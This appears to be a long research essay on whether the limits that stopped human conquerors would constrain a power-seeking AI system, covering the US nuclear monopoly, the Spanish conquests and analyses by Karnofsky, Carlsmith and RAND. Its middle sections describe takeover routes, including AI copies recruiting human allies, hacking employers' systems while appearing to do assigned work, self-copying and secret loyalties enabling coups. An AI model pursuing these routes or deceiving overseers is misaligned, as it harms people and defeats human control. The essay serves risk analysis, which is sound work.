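From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also had the world's largest economy, and its main rivals were in ruins. No state has had a better claim to a decisive strategic advantage, but American leaders did not try to rule the world.

American leaders showed little sign of wanting to rule the world after the Second World War. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. The Soviet Union, which could expect to be outvoted at the United Nations, rejected the plan.

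The American monopoly on atomic bombs was also limited by how few bombs the country had and how hard they were to use. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. In the early years it stored the bombs in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 it had only about 30 aircraft that could drop them.

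One reader of Grace's summary suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities during the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A secret American study from May 1949 supports the reply. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

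A third reader argued that the attitude to risk mattered more than the odds. Given a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, the United States would probably not have tried, while an AI system that didn't mind risk and cared about the very distant future might have. American leaders in 1945 had a lot to lose, so they would probably have needed a high chance of success before trying.

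They also didn't know how long the monopoly would last. As late as July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom finds that leading projects in history have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The four-year nuclear lead was therefore long by historical standards, but still too short for the United States to build an overwhelming arsenal at the rate it was working.

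It is hard to say how much each explanation contributed. A country that wanted to rule the world would have built bombs faster and kept its army, so the small stockpile is partly evidence about motive. Grace also notes that even if the United States had dominated the world, any small group within it would have struggled to do the same.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual evidence that a small group can take over a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in November 1532.

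A reader of Grace's summary offered both as examples of decisive strategic advantage, because each time a few hundred men had conquered a large empire without reinforcements from Europe. But Cortés had much more help than this suggests. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its men. Even so, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital that summer and killed hundreds of Spaniards. When he returned to besiege the city in 1521, Spaniards made up only a few per cent of his army. He had about 900 of them and tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had fought for decades.

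Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic that may also have been smallpox probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s. His sons Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but nobody knows how well they would have done with these against a healthy and united opponent.

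Another of Grace's readers doubted for these reasons that the Spaniards had a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, answered that finding local allies was part of how they won, and that an AI system could look for human allies too. He is right that using other people's quarrels takes skill, but the Spaniards were also helped by their immunity to smallpox, which took no skill, and by an epidemic that Cortés could not have planned on.

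Neither conqueror ended up ruling in his own right. The Spanish crown removed Cortés as governor of Mexico within a few years. Pizarro had to put down a major Inca revolt in 1536 and 1537. The Pizarros later executed a former partner, whose supporters killed Pizarro in 1541. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572. Spain's power lasted because it could keep sending officials, settlers and soldiers, which no individual could have done.

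These cases are still the strongest evidence that inequality matters. By 1813, Napoleon's opponents had learned to fight as he did, but Atahualpa had no experience of horses or guns and did not expect 168 men to attack him in front of his own army. A side that has never faced its opponent's methods may lose before it can learn to counter them.

### How often rivals stop a rising power

Many scholars of international relations have held that no state can dominate the others for long, because other leading states respond to the threat of domination by forming alliances, building up their own forces, or copying the leader's methods. If this happened everywhere, it would be a strong reason to expect any would-be world ruler to fail.

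Scholars developed this theory to explain modern Europe, so Kaufman and colleagues tested it elsewhere. Their book has eight case studies, including Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, Rome and early modern East Asia. They count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. In their cases, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Eight cases can't establish exactly how often hegemony occurs, but they are enough to refute the claim that balance is universal.

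Resistance to a rising power may fail for several reasons. Stopping it benefits every state, so each would like to leave the work to the others. Some prefer to join the strongest side and share the gains. States may not know which rival is the greatest threat, and may help one would-be ruler defeat another. The rising power can also offer states separate deals, or bribe officials and encourage factions inside the states it wants to conquer.

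States that delay uniting against a conqueror can end up much weaker than it. Suppose state A has a strength of 40, and B and C have 30 each. Together, B and C outweigh A by 60 to 40. But if C stays out while A conquers B, and A can use half of B's strength, A will have 55 to C's 30. If A were bad at governing conquered territory and got nothing from B, it would still have only 40. How well an empire can use what it conquers therefore affects whether the remaining states get a second chance to stop it.

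Qin followed roughly this course in ancient China. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. The last, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting while the others fell, and then surrendered with little resistance. Qin now ruled every state in the system, but its rule lasted only about 15 years. The First Emperor died in 210 BCE, rebellions broke out the next year, and the dynasty had collapsed by 206 BCE.

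Rome kept its conquests for much longer. It began as one of many city-states in Italy, and after annexing Egypt in 30 BCE, it controlled or dominated the whole Mediterranean coast. But Kaufman and colleagues point out that Rome still had powerful peoples beyond its borders, such as the Germanic tribes and the advanced Parthian Empire. In their account, expansion regularly brings an empire into contact with new opponents, and pressure from the empire can lead neighbouring tribes to form their own states. Today there are no outsiders left to meet, so a state that overcame all its present rivals would not encounter new ones.

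*Balancing on Land and at Sea*, an article in *International Security*, argues that balance-of-power theory fits Europe, and perhaps some other self-contained continents, but not the global maritime system. Leading sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory, which gives other states less reason to unite against them. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post by a reviewer of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, though perhaps not a weak one.

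Coalitions have therefore been a much less reliable barrier than the European record suggests. States have repeatedly dominated the systems of states they belonged to. Distance, internal conflicts, or peoples they had not yet reached often kept them from ruling the world.

### Which limits come from being human

Most of the limits on conquerors exist partly because conquerors are human and partly for reasons that would apply to any agent. The table separates the two parts.

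| Limit | What comes from being human | What binds any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Rulers age and die, and their heirs fight over the succession | Opponents may destroy or disable it |
| Attention | One person can be in only one place and follow only a few matters at once | Time and resources for making decisions are finite |
| Dependence on others | One body can do little, so a ruler needs people who may refuse | It needs some way to act on the physical world, and others may control it |
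| Communication | People take time to read, think and reply | Signals take time to travel |
| Holding territory | Soldiers need food, pay and rest | Control uses up resources, and the people under it can resist |
| Rivals | Other humans have roughly the same abilities | Opponents who can still do damage may combine or copy its methods |
| Uncertainty | Pride, fear and flattery distort a ruler's judgement | No agent can foresee everything its opponents will do |

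Slow communication was an obstacle to ruling the world mostly before the telegraph. Since then, rulers have been able to send orders across the world in minutes or hours, yet nobody has ruled it, so slow messages can't have been the only obstacle. A signal travelling at the speed of light can reach the far side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, but the people who receive an order still need time to understand it and carry it out.

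Mortality and dependence on followers were major reasons for failure in the four cases. Möngke's death divided the Mongols, and Napoleon's marshals ended his first reign. Both limits come largely from being human, although an AI system that relied on people to run its machines would have some of the same dependence.

Some limits apply to every agent but restrain some agents more than others. Any conqueror must use resources to hold territory, but the amount depends on how well the people there can resist. A coalition restrains an agent only if its members are strong enough together and can agree in time. Human would-be rulers have nearly always faced opponents who could match or learn their methods within a few years, so history provides very little evidence about agents whose opponents could not.

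## Whether the limits on humans would hold for a more capable system

Some of the limits that stopped human conquerors wouldn't apply to an AI system, because a program doesn't age and copies of it can run in many places at once. Other limits would slow it about as much as they slowed those conquerors, and several depend on what people let AI systems control.

### Copies instead of one mortal ruler

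Death is the easiest limit to remove. A system with copies on computers in several countries would survive the destruction of any one computer and would never need an heir. It would avoid succession disputes like those that broke up the Mongol Empire, as long as its copies cooperated. Carlsmith notes that even identical copies might not cooperate. If each copy wanted power for itself, they would be rivals.

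Copying also gets round the limit on attention, since each copy can deal with a different matter. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimates how many copies there might be. He assumes a system that can do roughly what a person could do while working remotely from a computer, rather than a superhuman one. He asks only whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they worked together, not whether they would want to attack it.

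The estimate relies on the assumption that training a system takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The computing that produced the system could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

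That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. By Karnofsky's comparison, this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies wouldn't sleep, so they could work all 8,760 hours of the year. A full-time employee works about 2,000, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

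The number of copies depends on how much computing it took to train the system compared with how much each copy takes to run. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Either way, people would outnumber the copies at first. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, until there are billions of them. This growth is the less certain part of his argument, because new chips come from a small number of factories that take years to build.

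Computers may also think faster than brains. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing, a machine could think about 10,000 times as fast as a person, completing 27 years of thought in a day. This is an estimate of what hardware might allow, and existing systems may not reach it.

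### The people who carry out orders

Alexander had to turn back when his soldiers refused to go on. An AI system that relied on human soldiers and officials could meet the same refusal, but a system that relied on other machines might not.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could exploit this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design. In each case, the plotters would need far fewer willing helpers than those behind earlier coups did.

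Identical machines are also more likely than people to all act the same way. The 1,000 followers in the last section, each 99.9% likely to obey, had only a 37% chance of all obeying. If 1,000 identical copies of an AI system, each also 99.9% likely to obey, receive the same order in the same circumstances, they will probably all respond the same way, so the chance that they all obey is close to 99.9%.

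But the same similarity could make refusal very reliable. If developers successfully train a system to reject orders to overthrow a government, every copy will reject them. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with checks for hidden loyalties. The protection that soldiers' refusals once provided would then depend on a few developers and the people who oversee them.

A human who seized power with AI might not keep it. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant argued that such a person would have to trust the AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them, so misaligned systems could very easily take power for themselves. The participant also thought that if the systems did hand over the power, this would be some evidence that they were following instructions.

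However capable a system is at strategy, it still depends on people to fight, make repairs and handle administration. That dependence ends when machines can do this work and people have put AI systems in charge of those machines.

### Whether people could switch it off

All the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario run on computers that people own, so people could unplug them. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but doesn't find it very reassuring. He thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories without the risk of shutdown.

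He suggests several ways the systems could get a headquarters. They could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and the allies could rent buildings in their own names. Copies working for a company could break into its computers and appear to be doing their assigned work. If armies already used AI systems to operate drones, the systems could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government for its help. From a headquarters, they could earn more money, build robots and develop weapons until attacking them became too dangerous.

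Limiting the number of copies wouldn't necessarily help. Karnofsky imagines a cautious world that runs only a few human-level systems and leaves most of its computers free for other work. A system that broke out could copy itself onto some of those computers, use the copies to earn money, and rent more computers.

These plans all require many steps, most of which have to stay secret. A large group of computers uses a lot of electricity, and allies can change their minds or go to the police. Karnofsky doesn't claim that any particular plan would work. He compares the systems to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks most people would find that alarming without knowing the details. The comparison is fair, except that humans could cut off the AI systems' power.

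He expects some warning signs before an attack, but points out that rebels often behave peacefully until they see a chance to win together. Governments may also fail to recognise the signs. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, governments have no common framework for analysing loss of control, and experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to it.

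### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, an American research organisation. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to calculate how much physical constraints would limit an AI system's ability to kill everyone, ignoring whether it would have that goal. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

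They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- Disease was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI system would then have to deal with the communities that isolated themselves.
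- Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to get a few hundred million tonnes made without anyone stopping it.

The hypothesis therefore held up well against nuclear war and less well against the other two scenarios. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed. The last requirement is a serious obstacle for present systems because they depend on infrastructure that would shut down without people (The Sociable, *RAND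 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that had taken control could decide what to do with people at any later time.

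The reply is right that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the example leaves out the German army, which had invaded four days before the bombing and was ready to occupy the country. The Germans then governed largely through Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs. An AI system would need a substitute for that army and people willing to govern on its behalf. One reader of the reply pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The study is good evidence that killing everyone by known methods would be hard, but it barely addresses how hard it would be to take control, or whether a more capable system would find other methods.

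Robots could considerably weaken the physical limit. In another paper, RAND warns that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI system. It adds that good security practices could reduce the risk if companies follow them.

Waiting would still slow down a system that had plenty of robots. Suppose a new weapon takes people ten years to develop: eight years of thinking, and two of building things and waiting for test results. If a system thinks 10,000 times as fast, the eight years shrink to about seven hours, but the project still takes two years, so it is only five times as fast overall. A cleverer system might shorten those two years by needing fewer tests, but it would be surprising if careful thought could replace all of them.

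### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that writers on AI risk often move too quickly from claims about capability to claims about power. In their view, people today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools. They see AI as another tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect people to keep deciding how much to let it do.

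Part of their argument is that people adopt new technology slowly. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products that use it and from the spread of those products through society. A language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor built on it is a product. Programmers then have to start using the editor and change how they work. Each step takes time, and people are especially slow in areas where mistakes can kill. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because they had to rearrange their factories.

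In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, so people have many chances to intervene after a system becomes capable. Many of the limits on a system's power also lie outside it, so greater capability doesn't automatically remove them.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a high test score as a measure of power. It applies less well to a system that takes power without permission. A hospital may need years to decide whether a program can diagnose patients, but a program could break into the hospital's computers before then. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society more resilient to such attacks, partly by using AI to find security flaws before attackers do, which could work if it is done in time.

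People may also hand over power sooner than this argument implies. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay comparing the two views, suggests that the pursuit of profit and the race between the United States and China will speed up adoption. The limits outside the system are real, but competition gives people reasons to remove them, since a company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't.

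### What nobody can predict

Some events are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring those conditions 1,000 times more accurately delays the same error by only about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measuring them a million times more accurately delays it by about 40 days. This limit matters because a ruler who could foresee everything would be very hard to stop.

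Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of much of politics. They predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that evidence has already contradicted some of these predictions, or soon will. It draws a parallel with chess. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people working with computers could still beat computers alone for some years. Today a human partner adds very little to the best programs.

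However, a system can win without predicting everything, because it can make several plans, watch what happens and adjust. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the plan succeeds only 36% of the time. If the system can retry each failed step once, with the same independent chance of success, each step has a 99.75% chance of working and the plan succeeds 95% of the time. Retrying helps only when the first failure doesn't alert anyone, so unpredictability protects people best when they can notice a failed attempt and respond to it.

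### Humans and other species

Humans largely control what happens to chimpanzees, and writers on AI risk often suggest that a superintelligent system could have similar control over humans. Whether the comparison is helpful depends on why humans became so powerful.

Humans' power can't come from individual intelligence alone. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, and for most of the time since, people lived in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Their descendants built cities and spacecraft because each generation learned from earlier ones and large numbers of people cooperated. Clever people can be helpless without the right knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at a creek in the Australian interior where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had eaten a local plant without preparing it properly.

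Experiments with apes support this account. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better on tasks that required learning from others or understanding what they meant. This suggests that humans have an early advantage in learning from each other. It doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well, because the children were only two.

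Brains still matter, since a chimpanzee raised in a library would not become an engineer. The best explanation is probably that human brains passed some threshold that let people accumulate knowledge, and that this knowledge gave them most of their power.

If individual intelligence were the main cause of human power, a system much more intelligent than people would probably dominate them even if it worked alone. The failures of human conquerors would be poor evidence against this, because the difference in intelligence between them and their opponents was no larger than is usual between people. If culture and cooperation matter more, there is less reason to fear a lone genius and more reason to fear a large, well-organised population of ordinary minds. AI systems start with a large share of humanity's written knowledge, and developers can copy whatever one system learns into others. The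 cultural explanation therefore gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of human-level copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that human culture includes AI, so an AI system should be compared with people using all their tools, including other AI systems, rather than with an unaided brain. This is correct as long as the tools do what their users want.

There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. Chimpanzees didn't build humans, and could not train them, inspect their brains or switch them off. Humans also don't have complete control over other species. They have driven many large animals to extinction, often without meaning to, but have not got rid of rats despite centuries of trying.

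### One dominant system or many

Other powerful AI systems may be the most natural protection against a powerful AI system. A human conqueror's rivals could often copy his methods, and an AI system's rivals might have nearly the same technology from the start.

Carlsmith thinks it is disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. He guesses that even the least capable system that counts as superintelligent could easily break out of the best containment available in 2025. But by the time such a system arrives, slightly weaker systems will have improved computer security, and some of them may be watching the new one. Competing developers will have strong systems too.

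How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one developer is 16 weeks ahead of the next. Its systems will be twice as effective as the rival's if effectiveness doubles every 16 weeks, but 256 times as effective if it doubles every two weeks. At the faster rate, a lead of a few months could be decisive, even though it would have been short by historical standards.

People may not be safe even if no single AI system has a decisive advantage. Carlsmith calls a system with that advantage an extreme case of a "global vulnerability condition", in which humans keep control of their future only because their efforts to restrict AI systems succeed, because the systems choose not to seek power, or both. For example, a company might know that its system could break through all its security, and rely on the system not trying to. Carlsmith expects this broader condition by default,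 since the AI systems people would use to restrain a dominant one could seek power themselves.

Karnofsky similarly argues that if AI systems share goals that conflict with those of humans and are willing to work together, it doesn't help that different companies own them. The balance of power then depends on the total resources of the AI systems compared with those of humans.

But a threat from many systems requires more to go wrong. Either the systems must first agree on a deal to act together, or enough of them must go wrong separately at around the same time. In Carlsmith's example, one company's system goes rogue, people ask another company's system to help stop it, and that system goes rogue too, without any arrangement between the two. If the second system goes rogue much later, people have time to deal with the first.

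The chance of people losing control depends on how many systems would have to seek power, and on whether they do so independently. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of seeking power, the chance of losing control is one in 10 billion if all ten must do so, and about 65% if one is enough. The first figure is too low if the systems share flaws, as they may if their developers use similar training methods. A 5% chance of a flaw that makes all ten seek power would raise that figure to about 5%.

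Dung adds that the first sufficiently capable system must be safe, and every later one must be safe too unless the existing systems can stop it. Whether they could stop it would depend partly on whether defending is easier than attacking. Carlsmith notes that in some areas weaker defenders may be able to hold off a stronger attacker. He also lists protections that don't rely on systems that might go rogue, such as AI programs that only look for flaws in code and have no long-term aims, tools whose workings people can verify, and infrastructure that people already control.

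### The argument that superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares think none of these protections would be enough against a superintelligence. They argue that nobody can say exactly how it would win, because anyone who could would be as good at strategy as it is, but that people can still predict that it would win. Similarly, a beginner playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves but can be nearly certain of losing.

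They expect a superintelligence to use methods that people haven't thought of, especially in poorly understood areas such as biology and the human mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. A skilled craftsman might follow it exactly and still be astonished when cold air came out, because he wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. Studying the known ways to attack humanity, as RAND did, would miss attacks of this kind. They also think people would get only one chance, because people couldn't correct their mistakes after losing to a superintelligence.

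Chess supports the argument less than it seems to. Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI system starts with whatever access people have given it. A strong player who gives up enough pieces at the start can lose to a much weaker one. In some games, skill alone can't force a win. A careful person can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. The real world offers far more possibilities than noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would probably find advantages that people had missed, but that doesn't show it could overcome any handicap. People can also be confident about Stockfish because it has played a huge number of games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete for control of the world.

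Another reply is that people will have time to learn. In many fields, AI has needed years or decades to go from doing a task at all to doing it far better than people. Chess programs took about 40 years to beat the world champion. If the most dangerous abilities improve this gradually, people will first meet systems that can cause serious trouble but can't win, so they can prepare for stronger ones. This reply is weaker than it used to be, because AI systems have made much of that progress in months on some recent tests of mathematics and reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a system that could not yet win might have good reason to wait.

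The conclusion is much more convincing for some systems than for others. A system that is vastly more capable than people and everything defending them, and that already controls factories and weapons, would very likely win. The chess comparison gives almost no guidance about a system that is somewhat better than people, runs on computers that others control and faces rivals of similar ability.

### Which limits history gives reason to rely on

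Short lives, divided attention and a shortage of loyal followers stopped human rulers because they were human, so history gives no reason to expect these limits to hold back an AI system. Copying the system removes most of them, even if it is no more intelligent than a person.

The historical record gives more support to limits that any agent would face. No ruler has been able to build, move or fight without some control over the physical world, and none has known in advance exactly how opponents would respond. A more capable system would need less time and make fewer mistakes, but these limits would still delay it and leave some risk of failure. The delay protects people only if they notice what is happening and can respond.

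Dependence on other people has restrained even the most powerful rulers, from Alexander to Napoleon. It would restrain an AI system too, as long as people operate the power stations, chip factories and weapons it needs. Rivals are a less dependable restraint, since they often failed to unite against human conquerors, and rival AI systems would help people only if they were strong enough and did not seek power themselves. People can keep both protections for some time, but as AI systems become more capable, people have more incentive to let them do more of the work.

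## How expected harm changes as capability rises

A more capable system is more likely to succeed if it tries to seize power, so it also has more reason to try. Its failures may do more damage too. A formula shows how these effects combine:

expected harm = a × [s × D + (1 − s) × d]

Here a is the chance that a system attempts to gain power, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. D is the damage to people from a successful attempt, and d is the damage from a failed one. The formula includes only harm from these attempts, not from ordinary accidents or people's misuse of AI.

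### An illustration

Suppose again that agents' success thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that every agent knows its true chance of success, and that failures do no damage. The share that try then equals s, so expected harm is s² × D.

| Chance of success (s) | Agents that try | Agents that take over (s²) | Agents that try and fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
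| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 1% |

Expected harm rises slowly at first and then quickly as an AI system becomes more capable. When a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success, raising that chance by one percentage point adds about 0.2 points to the overall chance of a takeover. At 90%, it adds about 1.8 points.

Spreading the thresholds evenly makes the arithmetic easy, but nobody has measured the thresholds of real systems. Suppose nine in ten systems had inhibitions that kept them from trying to take over, whatever their odds of success. The values in the last three columns would then fall to a tenth of their size, and even systems with a 99% chance of succeeding if they tried would take over only 9.8% of the time.

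Copies of one AI system probably share a single threshold, the chance of success at which they will try to gain power. If it is 90%, none of the copies will try when their chance of success is 89%, and all of them will try when it is 91%. People who don't know the threshold would see a long period of good behaviour and then a sudden change. Someone who initially considered every threshold from 0% to 100% equally likely, and then saw no attempts at 89%, should think there is about an 18% chance that the copies will try at 91%, because the threshold must lie in the remaining 11 percentage points and the increase covers two of them.

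### Mistaken and failed attempts

Real agents would sometimes misjudge their chances, and overconfidence matters most in weak ones. If every agent with a 10% chance of success believed it had a 40% chance, 40% of them would try. Takeovers would rise from 1% to 4%, and failed attempts from 9% to 36%. Agents with a 90% chance have little room to overestimate it, so even if all of them felt certain of success, takeovers would rise only from 81% to 90%.

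If thresholds are evenly spread, overestimates and underestimates of the same size roughly cancel out, but they don't if most agents are contented. Suppose every agent has a 90% threshold for attempting a takeover and a true 50% chance of success. Agents that judge their chances correctly will never try. If one in 20 wrongly puts its chance above 90%, those agents will try and half of them will succeed, so 2.5% of all agents will take over. A typical agent's caution is then a poor guide to the risk, because every attempt comes from an agent that has misjudged its chances.

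Greater capability probably helps an agent judge its own chances of success. This would prevent some reckless attempts by weak agents, but strong agents that had underestimated themselves would no longer hesitate.

Failed attempts to gain power can also do damage. If a failed attempt does a fifth as much damage as a successful one, then at a 10% chance of success, expected harm is 2.8 times what it would be if failures were harmless, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from failures. At a 99% chance of success, failures account for only about 0.2% of expected harm. The damage from a failure also depends on what the system controls. A chatbot's failed attempt might take an engineer an afternoon to fix, but a system that runs a country's electricity supply could black out several cities before people stopped it.

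People can also learn from failed attempts that something is wrong. In the table, there are nine failures for every success when the chance of success is 10%, but only one failure for every 99 successes when it is 99%. People who plan to learn from failed attempts will therefore have to learn nearly everything from weaker systems, whose methods and motives may differ.

### Stronger defenders

A system's chance of success depends on its opponents' strength as well as its own. As a simple rule, let s, the chance of success, be the system's strength divided by the combined strength of the system and its opponents. A system with a strength of 1 against defenders with a strength of 9 has a 10% chance. If the system becomes nine times as strong and the defenders stay the same, its chance rises to 50%. With an even spread of thresholds, the expected harm then rises from 1% of D to 25%. If the defenders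 also become three times as strong, the system's chance is 25% and the expected harm is about 6% of D. If the defenders' strength always grows in proportion to the system's, the expected harm stays at 1% of D.

In real contests, the chance of success doesn't always change this smoothly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted weakness. It asked three OpenAI models to take administrative control of one part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. On this task, the chance of success rose from about zero to about one between one model and its successor.

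GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, was also faster. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, says that one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had expected to use the network for several months. A faster attack leaves defenders less time to notice it and respond.

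AISI's network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and he advised organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days. The test is therefore strong evidence that these models can get past good passive defences, but we can infer little from it about their chances against people trying to stop them.

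### Which dangers dominate at each level

Much of the harm from AI may be unrelated to power-seeking, especially when systems are weak. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of capability. They count only events that would cause human extinction or end civilisation. The table gives some of their examples.

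| Level | What the system is like | Typical catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Perhaps superhuman at one kind of task, but unable to improve itself and dependent on people | An accident in critical infrastructure, a mistaken command to an army of robots, or terrorists' use of AI in biotechnology |
| Young AI | Slightly above human level and improving itself, but still at risk from people | The system kills people to gain control, or causes a disaster so that it can escape |
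| Mature AI | In control of the Earth, or of more than the Earth | The system pursues a goal that leaves no room for people, fights another AI, or stops working |

A catastrophe involving narrow AI usually starts with a person's mistake or malice. The damage then depends on how many machines the faulty or hostile program reaches and how powerful they are. A program that reached the controls of nuclear weapons, for instance, would not need to reach many machines. Turchin and Denkenberger think this danger grows if superintelligence arrives late, because more dangerous hardware will be in use by then. They also think methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow systems, which are dangerous mainly because of the people who build and use them.

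On one account, a young AI has to fight for its survival because it is capable enough to alarm people but not yet safe from them. Damage may therefore not always rise with capability. A system that could only just win might have to destroy a great deal to do so, while a much stronger one could take control with little fighting. What the stronger system did afterwards would depend on its goals.

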